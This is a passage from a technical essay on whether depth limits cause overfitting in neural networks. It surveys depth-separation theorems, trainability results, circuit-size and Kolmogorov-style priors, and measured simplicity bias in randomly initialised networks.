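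The commenter also suggested penalizing wire length. In three dimensions, a table with a million entries would be at least about 100 entries across, so signals would take time to cross it. The penalty would therefore apply to large tables even when their nominal depth is small.

Each unit in a neural network usually takes input from the whole previous layer, like a gate with many inputs. But if the designer fixes the width, removing layers also removes weights. The objection that a depth limit excludes nothing therefore applies to proposals that let width grow freely, including the wide, shallow models that supporters of a depth penalty have in mind.

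### Functions that shallow networks cannot represent cheaply

Since parity is easy for neural networks, the case against limiting their depth relies on other functions. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used the zigzags that stacked layers can produce. For every whole number k, he constructed a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs by at least 1/64 on average from that of any network with at most k layers and 2^k units.

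The proof counts how often a network's output crosses the value ½ along a line. A ReLU network with m units in l layers crosses it at most 2(2m/l)^l times. The number of layers is in the exponent and the number of units is only in the base, so adding layers can raise the count much faster than adding units. If one function crosses ½ far more often than another, the two must be on opposite sides of ½ over many of the first function's swings.

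The advantage appears only at great depth. With k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, and the theorem rules out only shallow networks with up to 1,024 units. With k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units in about 16,000 layers, and a 20-layer network would need more than a million units to match it.

Eldan and Shamir proved a separation between two layers and three, counting the output as a layer. Their function depends, to a close approximation, only on the input's distance from the origin. In a three-layer network, the first hidden layer can approximate the square of each coordinate, the squares add up to the squared distance, and the second hidden layer can apply a function to that sum. The network's width grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

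In a two-layer network, each hidden unit varies in only one direction, and the output is a sum of such functions. Eldan and Shamir multiplied this sum by a weighting that reflects how likely each input is, then decomposed the result into waves of different frequencies and directions. These waves lie in narrow tubes, one for each unit. In high dimensions, a tube covers an exponentially small share of the possible directions. The high-frequency waves of their target function are spread over all directions, so a two-layer network needs exponentially many units to cover enough of them.

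These results matter for overfitting because a learner needs a class that contains a good function. If the only shallow class containing one is exponentially large, its VC dimension may be far higher than that of a deep class of modest size. Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), draws this conclusion, arguing that needing fewer units brings a direct statistical benefit. Extra layers raise capacity when the number of weights is fixed, as the VC bounds show, but they can also reduce the number of weights a task needs.

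For a decade, nobody could extend these exponential gaps to two fixed depths when the shallower network had three or more layers. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) does so for every pair of consecutive depths. For d inputs and any k of at least 2, it constructs a function that a network with k + 1 layers can compute with width proportional to d⁴. A network with k layers has a squared error of at least 1/24 on this function unless its width exceeds 2^d / (2d(k − 1)), which is almost seven billion units for 40 inputs and k = 3.

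The construction places 2^d tiny copies of a hard function so that no flat boundary can cut through more than d of them. Each unit in the first layer has one such boundary, where it switches on or off. A narrow first layer therefore leaves most copies uncut, and on each of those it computes a linear function, which the next layer can absorb. The network then has to solve the previous, equally hard problem with one layer fewer. Repeating the argument removes the layers one at a time.

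This arrangement requires either inputs exponentially far from the origin or an exponentially steep function. Ordinary data may contain nothing similar. Safran also cites a result by Daniel Hsu and colleagues showing that a two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded steepness to any fixed accuracy when the inputs are spread uniformly over a cube. But the lack of known separations for better-behaved functions is only weak evidence that none exist. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed that, for networks of four or more layers, proving some such separations would also settle long-standing problems about threshold circuits.

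### Whether training can find them

A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) presents the separations as solid theoretical support for deep architectures. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) argued that such results deserve some suspicion unless they take training into account.

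Fractals are shapes that contain smaller copies of themselves. The Cantor set, for example, is built by removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining segment, and so on. The task is to classify points as lying in the remaining segments or in the gaps. A deep network can fold the copies on top of each other and process them all at once, so the depth it needs grows only in proportion to the number of rounds of removal, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units.

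The difficulty of training depends on where the examples lie. If many of the negative examples come from the large early gaps, a shallow network can classify a good share of them, and a deep one can improve from there. If they all come from the smallest gaps, classifying them depends almost entirely on the finest detail. The limited number of bends in a network with random starting weights will very probably miss all the short segments that contain the examples. The network is then linear on each segment, and the positive and negative examples balance out, so the average gradient is zero and gives no indication of how to adjust the weights.

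The theorem applies only to very fine detail. For a network ten layers deep and 100 units wide, allowing a 1% chance of exception, it applies at about 45 rounds, when the segments are shorter than 10^−21 of the original line. But Malach and Shalev-Shwartz saw the effect with only five rounds when they trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional version of the Cantor set. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better, and a wide enough five-layer network made almost no errors. As more of the examples came from the finest gaps, the accuracy of the best five-layer network fell sharply. Another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, showed no such effect when the networks were wide enough.

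Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture more generally that if shallow networks can do hardly better than guessing on a task, gradient descent will also fail to train deep networks to do it. If so, the largest depth separations involve functions that no network would learn in practice, and nothing is lost by excluding them with a depth limit. Depth would still help with the many real tasks that a shallow network can do passably and a deep one can do well.

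*Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent can efficiently learn functions that output 1 inside a ball around the origin and 0 outside. The network it trains has one hidden layer and an additional nonlinear step at the output. These functions are hard to approximate with a shallower architecture, so the result shows that gradient descent can exploit an advantage of depth in at least one natural case. It does not refute the conjecture, which concerns tasks where shallow networks are close to guessing.

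### Learning from fewer examples with a third layer

The separations so far concern the number of units, which matters less if very wide networks can still generalise. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) allowed unlimited width and asked how many examples a learner needs. Their learner penalises large weights. A function's penalty is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of the given depth can represent it, divided by the number of layers. The learner returns a network that no alternative beats on both training error and penalty. Weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting that penalises large weights, is one way to make this trade-off.

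The target function takes two points on a sphere in d dimensions, multiplies their matching coordinates and adds up the products. It then multiplies this sum by √d and applies a zigzag with 3d cycles. A three-layer network can approximate the sum in one hidden layer and apply the zigzag in the next. A two-layer network has only one hidden layer, so it can't compute the sum before applying the zigzag.

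Parkinson and colleagues proved that with fewer than 2^(Cd) examples, for some constant C, the two-layer learner has an expected squared error of at least 0.0001 once d is large enough. This remains true even if it can choose between accuracy and small weights with full knowledge of its error on new data. The three-layer learner reaches any error ε with probability at least 1 − δ from a number of examples proportional to

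d^15 · log(1/δ) / ε².

The proof for two layers compares the weights needed to approximate the target with those needed to memorise the examples. To approximate the target closely, a two-layer network needs a total weight size that grows exponentially with d. But it can fit m examples exactly with a total weight size of about 45·m^((d+3)/(d−1)), which is roughly proportional to m when d is large. Until the number of examples is exponential in d, memorising them therefore takes smaller weights than approximating the target. A learner that favours small weights will then return a network that fits the examples but does not closely approximate the target.

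With three layers, the cost of the true function grows only as d^(5/2), so the learner never has to return a function with a higher cost than that. For three-layer networks of cost at most M, the generalisation gap is at most about M³ divided by the square root of the number of examples. Substituting d^(5/2) for M makes the numerator d^(15/2), and squaring that gives the d^15 in the requirement on the number of examples.

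This is the closest theoretical counterpart to the claim that a depth limit can cause overfitting. Both learners have the same kind of preference for simple functions, and both may use as many units as they need. Without the extra layer, the rule counts as more complicated than the list of examples. Greater width does not help, because the two-layer result also holds for every finite width above three times the number of examples.

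Parkinson and colleagues also proved that, in this setting, if two layers can learn a function from a number of examples that grows polynomially with d, three layers can too. When two layers can learn the function, some two-layer network with a moderate weight norm must approximate it. Adding a layer that passes its input on unchanged makes this a three-layer network whose weight norm is still moderate, so the same bound on the generalisation gap applies.

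A polynomial difference can be large, however. The guarantee for three layers requires a number of examples that grows with roughly the sixth power of the number two layers need. If two layers learned a task from 1,000 examples, three layers could need vastly more without contradicting the theorem. Parkinson and his colleagues believe their bounds are loose, but the proved bounds still allow a shallow network to have a substantial practical advantage on simple tasks.

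The setting is also narrow. The inputs are uniformly distributed, the labels contain no noise, and the target oscillates faster as d grows, which may not be typical of practical tasks. The theorem assumes that the learner finds a suitable network and does not show that gradient descent would. It also compares only two layers with three, so it is not evidence that a 100-layer network needs fewer examples than a 30-layer one.

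### Does the world have depth?

Whether these special functions matter depends on what real data are like. Hoang and Guerraoui (2018), in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, conjecture that most real-world data, and most problems people want to solve with them, have large logical depth. Logical depth, a term from Charles Bennett, is the running time of the shortest program that produces an object. A deep object has a short description, but producing the object from it takes a long time. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A string of random bits is also shallow, because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it.

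Hoang and Guerraoui add that the computation must take a long time even when many computers work in parallel, since a wide network can do parallel work in a few layers. Their examples include living organisms, which grow from a fairly short genome over weeks or months, and fractals, which come from repeating a simple rule. Another example is cellular automata, grids of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule and can become very hard to predict. If such cases are typical, a tight depth limit would exclude the short rules behind the data and leave only long approximations to them.

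The examples are suggestive, but a long process does not always produce a deep result. Flipping a switch once for each 1 in a list of 1,024 bits takes up to 1,024 consecutive steps, yet a tree of XOR gates computes the final position in ten levels. An embryo's cells work in parallel, and its development takes months partly because chemistry is slow. Hoang and Guerraoui accept that a sequential process can produce data of little logical depth, and they base their conjecture on the present state of the universe rather than on physics being sequential.

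Predicting something about data can also be much easier than producing the data. A model that labels a photograph as a cat needs only a function from pixels to labels, which could be shallow even if the process that produced the photograph was deep. The model doesn't have to reconstruct how the cat evolved and grew, or even the path of the light. The conjecture covers problems as well as data, but the examples are mostly about how the data arose.

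Hoang and Guerraoui see the success of very deep neural networks as evidence that some efficient computations are inherently sequential. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and NC is the class that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth of at most some fixed power of log n, where n is the input size. Most computer scientists believe that P contains problems outside NC, which would make those problems inherently sequential. Inputs to neural networks are usually smaller than a billion bits, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. If P equalled NC, they argue, using many more than 30 layers should bring little improvement, but researchers had reported gains with more than 1,200.

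That inference is weak. NC allows depth to grow as any fixed power of the logarithm, and if the logarithm is 30, its square is already 900, before counting constant factors. A layer of a neural network also does much more computation than a level of two-input gates. And a deeper network may do better because it has more weights or is easier to train, even if nothing it computes requires that many steps.

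The conjecture also lacks a precise form. Hoang and Guerraoui say it still needs a rigorous definition of depth that remains valid under parallel computing, and a proof that shallow networks cannot compute functions of great depth. No general method can find the shortest program for a data set, so researchers cannot simply measure the data's logical depth. Experiments with networks can test a narrower claim about particular tasks. If a shallow network of reasonable size predicts well, the task does not need much depth, but if it predicts badly, the task may be deep or training may have missed a shallow solution.

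## The case for counting circuit size instead

Counting gates avoids having to decide in advance how many steps a task needs. On this view, Occam's razor should favor the circuit that fits the data with the fewest gates, whatever its depth. The five-level tree and the 19-level chain of XOR gates are equally simple rules for the parity of 20 bits, and the two-level table with half a million gates is far more complicated than either.

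### Gates as a description

The finite-class theorem gives a stronger guarantee against overfitting when hypotheses have shorter descriptions, and a circuit can be described by listing its gates. By Xu's count, describing a circuit with 20 inputs and 20 gates takes just under 300 bits, while the truth table of a function with 20 input bits takes 1,048,576.

Every function has a two-level circuit, so limiting depth does not shorten a description in this way. A limit on the number of gates, however, excludes almost all functions. By the same count, circuits with 30,000 two-input gates can compute at most about 2^1,012,000 of the 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits.

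In *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023) turned this preference into a prior, which assigns each function a probability before any data arrive. Their circuits use only NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise, and which can be combined to compute any Boolean function. Sampling from the prior means first picking a number of gates, with small numbers more likely, and then picking a circuit of that size at random. A function's probability is the total probability of all the circuits that compute it.

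Their main results concern a simpler learner, which sees a function's outputs one at a time and predicts each from the smallest circuit that fits the outputs so far. If every circuit of that size that fits them predicts wrongly, fitting the new output takes at least one more gate. The learner never needs more gates than the smallest circuit for the whole function, so the number of such errors cannot exceed that circuit's size. The parity of 20 bits can be computed with 19 XOR gates, each made of four NAND gates, so the learner would make at most 76 such errors in over a million predictions. This count excludes ties, where equally small circuits disagree and the learner has to guess, and the bound on ties is much weaker. Unlike the finite-class theorem, the argument does not need randomly drawn examples.

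Noise is harder to handle. Suppose one label in ten is flipped at random among 10,000 examples of parity. A circuit that fits them all must record which labels were flipped. This takes roughly 400 gates, plus a number proportional to the length of the input, by a theorem of Chashkin cited in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024). Most of the smallest circuit that fits the data would then be used to record the flips. The paper proves that the smallest neural networks that fit noisy labels overfit in a "tempered" way, making more errors than necessary but doing better than chance. A learner that accepts some training errors in exchange for fewer gates, as in structural risk minimisation, could avoid fitting the flipped labels.

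### Small circuits and short programs

The best-known rival to gate count is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal from the 1960s, predicts by averaging over all programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend this choice in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Any learner that beats chance on some data must do worse than chance on other data, so it needs a starting bias that the data cannot supply. No computable method can do much better than a learner biased towards short programs, unless the method's own code is long or already contains information about the data.

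Every small circuit can be turned into a fairly short program that lists the gates and adds a fixed routine for evaluating them. But a short program does not always yield a small circuit, because a program can describe a step once and repeat it many times. For example, computing the parity of 1,024 bits takes a one-line loop in a program but 1,023 XOR gates in a circuit. Wyeth and Sturtivant note that the standard way of converting a program into a circuit lays out every step the program executes, so a short program that runs for a long time may become an enormous circuit.

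Hoang and Guerraoui conjecture that most real data have short descriptions but need long computations. If so, a learner that counts gates may also choose an approximation over the true rule. The risk is smaller than with a depth limit, because a chain of a thousand gates adds only a thousand to the count.

Circuits have practical advantages over programs. A circuit always finishes, in time proportional to its number of gates, whereas no general method can decide whether a program will stop. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference can be expressed as a preference for short descriptions if the language is chosen to suit it. They propose measuring length relative to the information a learner already has, so that "Text of Hamlet" is a complete description of the play for someone who knows where to find a copy.

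Gate count depends on the choice of gates, but only mildly if each gate has two inputs. But allowing gates that compute elaborate functions could make almost anything look simple.

### From gates to weights

No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit that fits some data does much better than trying every circuit. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that training a residual network may solve this problem approximately. Each layer of a residual network adds its result to the values it receives instead of replacing them.

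The argument concerns functions whose inputs and outputs are real numbers. A circuit can approximate such a function by reading the binary digits of the input and producing binary digits of the output. Let C(f, ε) be the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates the function f with a root-mean-square error of at most ε. Jacot groups functions by how fast this number grows as the error shrinks:

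C(f, ε) ≤ c · ε^(−γ).

Here c and γ (gamma) are constants. Halving the error doubles the permitted number of gates if γ is 1 and multiplies it by eight if γ is 3. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on measurements of how slowly they improve with more data. This estimate is rough because it uses a formula for squared error, and researchers score language models differently.

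A set of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Sets of functions with small circuits are not usually convex, because averaging a thousand functions seems to take a thousand circuits. Jacot's central theorem is that for γ above 2, the set of functions that satisfy the bound is convex up to a constant factor. An average of its members needs at most a constant factor more gates, no matter how many functions are averaged.

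The proof estimates the average from a random sample of the functions. Using an accurate circuit for every sampled function would make the total circuit too large, so the proof uses small, crude circuits for a large sample and then adds corrections, which are the differences between each level of accuracy and the next. These differences shrink as accuracy improves, so each correction needs a smaller sample than the last, and only a few of the most accurate circuits are needed. If γ is above 2, those few circuits account for most of the total size, which stays proportional to ε^(−γ). The crude circuits alone exceed that size if γ is below 2. Jacot calls the range above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo", after the standard name for estimation by random sampling.

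Convexity matters because a method that only moves downhill cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum of a convex problem. But circuits are discrete, so there is no slope to follow. Jacot therefore defines a matching measure of complexity, R, for residual networks, whose weights do have a slope. In its simplest form, R is the sum of each weight's absolute size multiplied by how strongly the output responds to changes in that weight.

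If R is small, most of the connections are dispensable. An engineer could delete connections at random, sparing the important ones more often, and enlarge the survivors to compensate. Leaving logarithmic factors aside, about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within ε of the original, regardless of the network's depth and width. With R = 10 and a tolerated error of 0.1, that is about 10,000 connections. (The rigorous proof uses a more complicated version of R, which also limits how much later layers can amplify an error.)

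Pruning turns a network with small R into a small circuit. To turn a circuit into a network, Jacot replaces AND with the minimum of its inputs, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign. The network evaluates the circuit at nearby points on a grid and blends the results into a continuous function. If, for some ω > 1 and every error ε, circuits with about ε^(−ω) gates can approximate a function to within ε, this construction gives networks with R of about ε^(1−ω). Substituting this R into R²/ε² gives circuits with about ε^(−2ω) gates.

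Converting a circuit into a network and back can therefore square the number of gates. If 1,000 gates are enough, minimising R guarantees only a circuit with about a million. This affects the bound on overfitting, because Jacot bounds the generalisation gap by counting circuits, as the finite-class theorem does. There are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, so the bound requires about 1,900 times as many examples for a million gates as for a thousand.

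Jacot suspects that the worst case is unusual. For functions built from smooth steps, each with d inputs and k derivatives, the guaranteed exponent is (d + 3)/k and the best possible is d/k. With 20 inputs and two derivatives, these exponents are 11.5 and 10, whereas squaring would give 20. The theorem also requires the function to be continuous, so it doesn't cover a function that jumps from 0 to 1, even though such a function needs only a tiny circuit.

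A bigger gap is that nobody has proved that gradient descent reaches either the smallest possible R or the smallest possible circuit, which are what the theorem compares. Ordinary training doesn't even penalise R. But the simple version of R has a slope that gradient descent could follow, and it is convex as a measure on functions, so Jacot hopes to use something like it to prove convergence for very wide networks.

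### A mild preference for parallel circuits

Depth comes back in when Jacot builds networks from circuits, because the bound on R in that direction uses a layered measure of size. Suppose the gates form L layers with n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_L gates. The measure is

(n₁^(2/3) + n₂^(2/3) + … + n_L^(2/3))^(3/2),

for whichever arrangement into layers makes it smallest. With a single layer, it equals the number of gates. Spreading the same gates over more layers raises it. If an XOR counts as one gate, the tree for 20-bit parity scores about 37 and the chain about 83, although both have 19 gates.

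Jacot states that this measure exceeds the number of gates by a factor of at most the cube root of the depth. The definition gives the square root, since a circuit with 100 layers of ten gates scores 10,000, ten times its number of gates. This is still a much milder penalty on depth than a depth limit, because a circuit can be any depth if the extra layers save enough gates. Even this penalty may not be real, because Jacot thinks the exponent of 2/3 is probably an artefact of the proof or of the way R is defined.

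### Networks that loop

In Jacot's networks every layer has its own weights, so a longer computation needs more weights. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies transformers that repeatedly apply the same block of layers, with a working memory that grows at each step. Such a network can run any program, and extra steps need no extra weights. Language models loop in a similar way when they write out their reasoning before answering.

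Musat assumes that every weight is a whole multiple of some fixed number δ. In the simplest case, the weight norm is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, measured in units of δ. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function. As K grows, the ratio between the smallest norm of any network that computes the function and

K / log₂K

approaches 1. The "=" in the paper's title leaves out the logarithm.

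The logarithm comes from recording the positions of the weights. A weight of limited precision stores a few binary digits in its value, but specifying which of a million possible connections it belongs to takes another 20. Musat turns a network into a program by listing the non-zero weights with their positions. For the reverse conversion, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a weight matrix, then adds a small network that reads the pattern and runs the program.

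The two quantities converge slowly. For a program of about a million binary digits, the formula gives about 52,000 non-zero weights, while Musat's construction uses about 387,000 just to store the program. The theorem also covers only the best possible networks and does not establish which ones training finds. It does not extend to random networks either. If one draws the weights of ever larger looped networks independently, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever produces output.

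A preference for small weights can therefore favour small circuits if the network cannot reuse its weights, or short programs if it can. A looped network applies the same weights at every step, so this preference does not penalise additional sequential steps.

### Searching one fixed circuit

Critics of circuit priors object that training only adjusts the weights of one circuit, whose wiring, size and running time the designer has already fixed. All settings of the weights give circuits with the same number of gates, so a preference for fewer gates cannot choose between them.

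The objection is right about running time. A hundred-layer network takes as long to compute a simple function as a complicated one, so training does not reward finishing early. This is a problem for the hope that ordinary training will act as a speed prior. The objection is weaker against counting gates, because many weight settings leave parts of a network idle or make them duplicate each other, so the computation that matters can be much smaller than the network.

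*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) made this reply precise for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts by assigning each possible weight setting a probability based on how likely random initialisation is to produce it. It then shifts probability towards the settings that fit the training data and predicts using the updated probabilities.

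Suppose a small network with W units per layer computes the target function. A much wider network can imitate it by replacing each of the W units with a group of near-copies. If the input has d bits, each copy needs at most about d + W + 1 quantities to be close to particular values, and its remaining weights can stay random. Imitating a smaller network constrains fewer quantities, so its imitations make up a larger share of all random networks of the larger width. The Bayesian learner therefore favours functions that small networks can compute, even though its own architecture never changes.

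The theorem applies to networks of fixed depth whose inputs are uniformly random strings of d bits. An infinitely wide Bayesian learner can learn a target from a number of examples polynomial in d if and only if some network of polynomial width, with weights of moderate size, computes the target almost perfectly. Vaintrob and Hänni show that an infinitely wide solution has a small equivalent by sampling polynomially many of its units. They keep the few directions in which the data have shaped those units and replace the rest with fresh random noise. This replacement barely changes the output.

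The result depends on how the random weights scale with width. Under another common scaling, an infinitely wide network acts like a method with fixed features, and such methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities. The forum note *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* tentatively compares that case to fitting a polynomial. The depth must also be fixed in advance, and the polynomials' exponents depend on it. The learner is therefore biased toward small circuits of a given depth, and the theorem does not show whether adding layers helps or hurts.

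Aaronson considered the most serious drawback of the finite-class theorem to be its assumption that new data come from the same source as the training data. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) weakened this assumption in a related result, an upper bound on the error of Bayesian neural networks that also holds when the sources differ.

However, Bayesian learning and gradient descent can give very different results. The forum post *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* presents a simple version of Vaintrob and Hänni's work. A reader asked whether a stack of layers, each with thousands of units, could learn the parity (XOR) of 1,000 bits. The short answer was "yes for bayesian learning, no for gradient descent".

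In the difficult version of the task, the learner does not know which input bits count towards the parity. A guess that wrongly adds or omits a single bit agrees with the true parity on exactly half of all inputs, which is no better than chance. Small changes to the weights therefore give gradient descent almost no improvement to follow. A Bayesian learner considers all weight settings at once, so it does not need to reach the right one through a series of small improvements.

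Gradient descent can learn parity if the training data include intermediate answers, such as the parity of each pair of inputs and of each group of four. The post describes experiments with up to 16 bits. The 16-bit network first learned the four-bit and eight-bit parities in its early layers and then combined them. Without intermediate answers, gradient descent can fail to learn a function even when a very small circuit computes it. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training finds the Bayesian solution, so the critics' objection still applies to gradient descent.

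## The case that deep networks already favour simple functions

Depth may also create its own bias towards simple functions. On this view, a deep network can represent very complicated functions but rarely computes one, because most settings of its weights produce simple functions. Adding layers would then strengthen this bias without ruling out complicated functions, and removing layers could make overfitting worse.

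Researchers can study this preference without training a network. They set a network's weights at random, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. The share of draws that produce a given function estimates that function's probability, and together these probabilities form the network's prior over functions. Many weight settings can produce the same function, so some functions can be far more probable than others even if all weight settings are equally probable.

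### An exact answer for random circuits

In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) calculated the prior exactly for circuits of random gates. Each level has as many gates as the circuit has inputs, every gate reads all the values from the level below, and a single gate at the top gives the output. Each gate is equally likely to be any function of the values it reads.

There are 16 functions of two inputs, and a single random gate computes each with probability 6.25%. Placing two more random gates between the inputs and that gate gives 16³ = 4,096 possible circuits. Of these, 680 always output 0 and another 680 always output 1, so each constant function now has a probability of 16.6%. Only 168 circuits, or 4.1%, compute XOR.

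Constant functions become more common as levels are added because information gets lost between levels. A two-input function has a truth table with four rows, one for each pair of input values. For each pair, the two lower gates pass a random pair of values to the top gate, which outputs the value in the matching row of its own table. Each row of the circuit's table is therefore a copy of a randomly chosen row of the top gate's table. If the top gate is an AND, whose table has one 1 and three 0s, all four copies are 0 with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. Adding another level at the bottom repeats the copying, and a table that contains only 0s can never regain a 1. Genetic drift follows the same arithmetic, since a gene variant can disappear from a small population by chance and cannot return without a new mutation.

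| Levels of random gates | Each constant function | Each function with one or three 1s, such as AND | Each function with two 1s, such as XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 24.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

For circuits with k inputs, the truth table has 2^k rows. Fink measures a function's information content by the number of bits needed to state how many 1s its table has, and then which of the tables with that many 1s it is. For a table with w 1s, this is

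I = log₂(2^k + 1) + log₂ C(2^k, w),

where C(2^k, w) is the number of tables with w 1s. With three inputs, a constant function takes 3.2 bits, the AND of all three inputs takes 6.2, and any function with four 1s takes 9.3.

With one level, a graph of log probability against information content is flat. As the number of levels grows, the graph for the non-constant functions tilts towards a straight line with a slope of −1, where each extra bit of information content halves a function's probability. The slope comes from the drift in the number of 1s in the truth table. In deep circuits, every number of 1s between none and all becomes roughly equally likely. With three inputs, eight truth tables have a single 1 and 70 have four, so each table with four 1s is much less likely than each table with one.

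If the circuit is too deep, the two constant functions have most of the probability. Fink estimates that they reach half of the total at a critical depth of order 2^k for k inputs, or roughly a hundred levels for 7 inputs and a million for 20. In the limit of infinite depth, each constant function has a probability of one half and every other function has a probability of zero.

The simplicity bias also takes many levels to build up. For 20 inputs and 100 levels, Fink's formula implies that the share of 1s in the truth table typically stays within about half a percentage point of 50%. Almost all such circuits would therefore compute functions with close to the maximum information content. The slope may already be near −1 for typical functions at that depth, but the simplest functions are still far too rare to matter.

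A more serious weakness is that a function's probability depends only on how many 1s its table has. XOR and "copy the first input" both have two, so they are equally likely. With more inputs, a function that copies one of them is exactly as likely as parity or any irregular table with the same number of 1s. The model copies each row independently, so nothing links the outputs for similar inputs.

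This prior would be almost useless for learning. Suppose a Bayesian learner using it sees half the rows of "copy the first input", and half of their labels are 1. It would give each unseen row a 50% chance of being 1, because only the number of 1s affects its predictions. Fink's model shows that stacking random operations can create a strong bias towards lopsided tables, but a learner also needs a bias towards regular patterns. Fink conjectures that repeatedly applying any irreversible local rule favours simple results, and reports a similar bias in unpublished work on circuits with a branching structure.

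### Neural networks with random weights

Neural networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, at least when their weights are moderate, so their priors can favour patterns that Fink's circuits ignore. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew random weights for a ReLU network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. Seven Boolean inputs have 128 possible patterns, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. If all were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly produce no repeats. Instead, some functions appeared many times, and the functions' probabilities varied by as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed them to measure.

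To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and applied a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts how many distinct chunks it needs to build the string. This is a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The probability of a function f with complexity K(f) roughly obeyed the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that do not depend on the function. Because this is only an upper bound, a complex function must be rare, but a simple one may be rare too.

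Other complexity measures gave similar results, including the number of operations in a small expression made of ANDs joined by ORs, which is a two-level circuit. By that measure, random networks with several layers tend to compute functions that small, shallow circuits could also compute. Valle Pérez and his colleagues also tested target functions that output equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Trained networks still made fewer errors on the simpler targets, so the bias toward simple functions involves more than the balance of outputs.

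A theorem that David McAllester proved in 1998 connects such a prior to overfitting. Let P be the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of those functions, weighted by the prior, is at most

(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln m + 1) / m.

Here ln(1/P) replaces the ln|H| of the finite-class theorem. If the functions that fit 10,000 examples have a total prior probability of 2^−100, the bound is below 1% for a failure probability of 1%, however many functions the network can represent. This guarantee for a preference bias requires no cap on capacity, but it is useful only if the prior gives enough probability to functions that fit the data.

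Valle Pérez and his colleagues estimated this bound for image tasks in which networks sorted 10,000 images into two groups of classes. For a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, the bound on handwritten digits was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32%. Both the bounds and the actual errors rose as the researchers replaced more labels with random ones.

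The theorem applies to a learner that picks among the functions that fit the data in proportion to their prior probability, but gradient descent might choose differently. In a test on one Boolean function, both methods had an average error of 5.8%. In the image experiments, however, the spread of the trained weights was about a tenth of the value used in the calculations. Using the measured spread instead raised the bounds above 50%, so the random-weight prior did not fully describe the training process.

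### Turning the bias down

The simplicity bias of ReLU networks hardly changes with the size of their random weights, which made it difficult to tell whether the bias caused the good predictions or merely accompanied them. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using tanh units, which squeeze each sum into the range from −1 to 1.

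Networks of tanh units have an ordered and a chaotic regime. In the ordered regime, the weights are small and different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. In the chaotic regime, the weights are large and nearly identical inputs grow apart until they have little in common. Increasing σ, the spread of the random weights after adjusting for layer width, moves the network into the chaotic regime and weakens its preference for simple functions.

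Mingard and his colleagues trained networks with ten hidden layers of 40 units on 64 of the 128 possible patterns of seven bits, then tested them on the other 64. A function picked at random from the 2^64 that fit any such training set gets half of the test patterns wrong on average. On simple targets, networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ = 8, although both had the same layers and units and fitted every training example.

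The difference comes from how the prior combines with the number of functions. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. At σ = 1, each function's probability falls at about the same rate, as 2^(−K), so the two trends cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At σ = 8, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but there are too few of them to make up the difference. Nearly all random networks at this setting therefore compute complex functions, and gradient descent does not overcome the effect.

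Even a small shortfall in the bias towards simple functions matters. If the probability of each function of complexity K bits fell as 2^(−0.9K), all the 120-bit functions together would be about a thousand times as likely as all the 20-bit ones.

Mingard and his colleagues could also predict from the prior which functions training would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that a function would fit the training data, averaged over the five most accurate functions at that level. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1% for an error of 10% and 64 examples.

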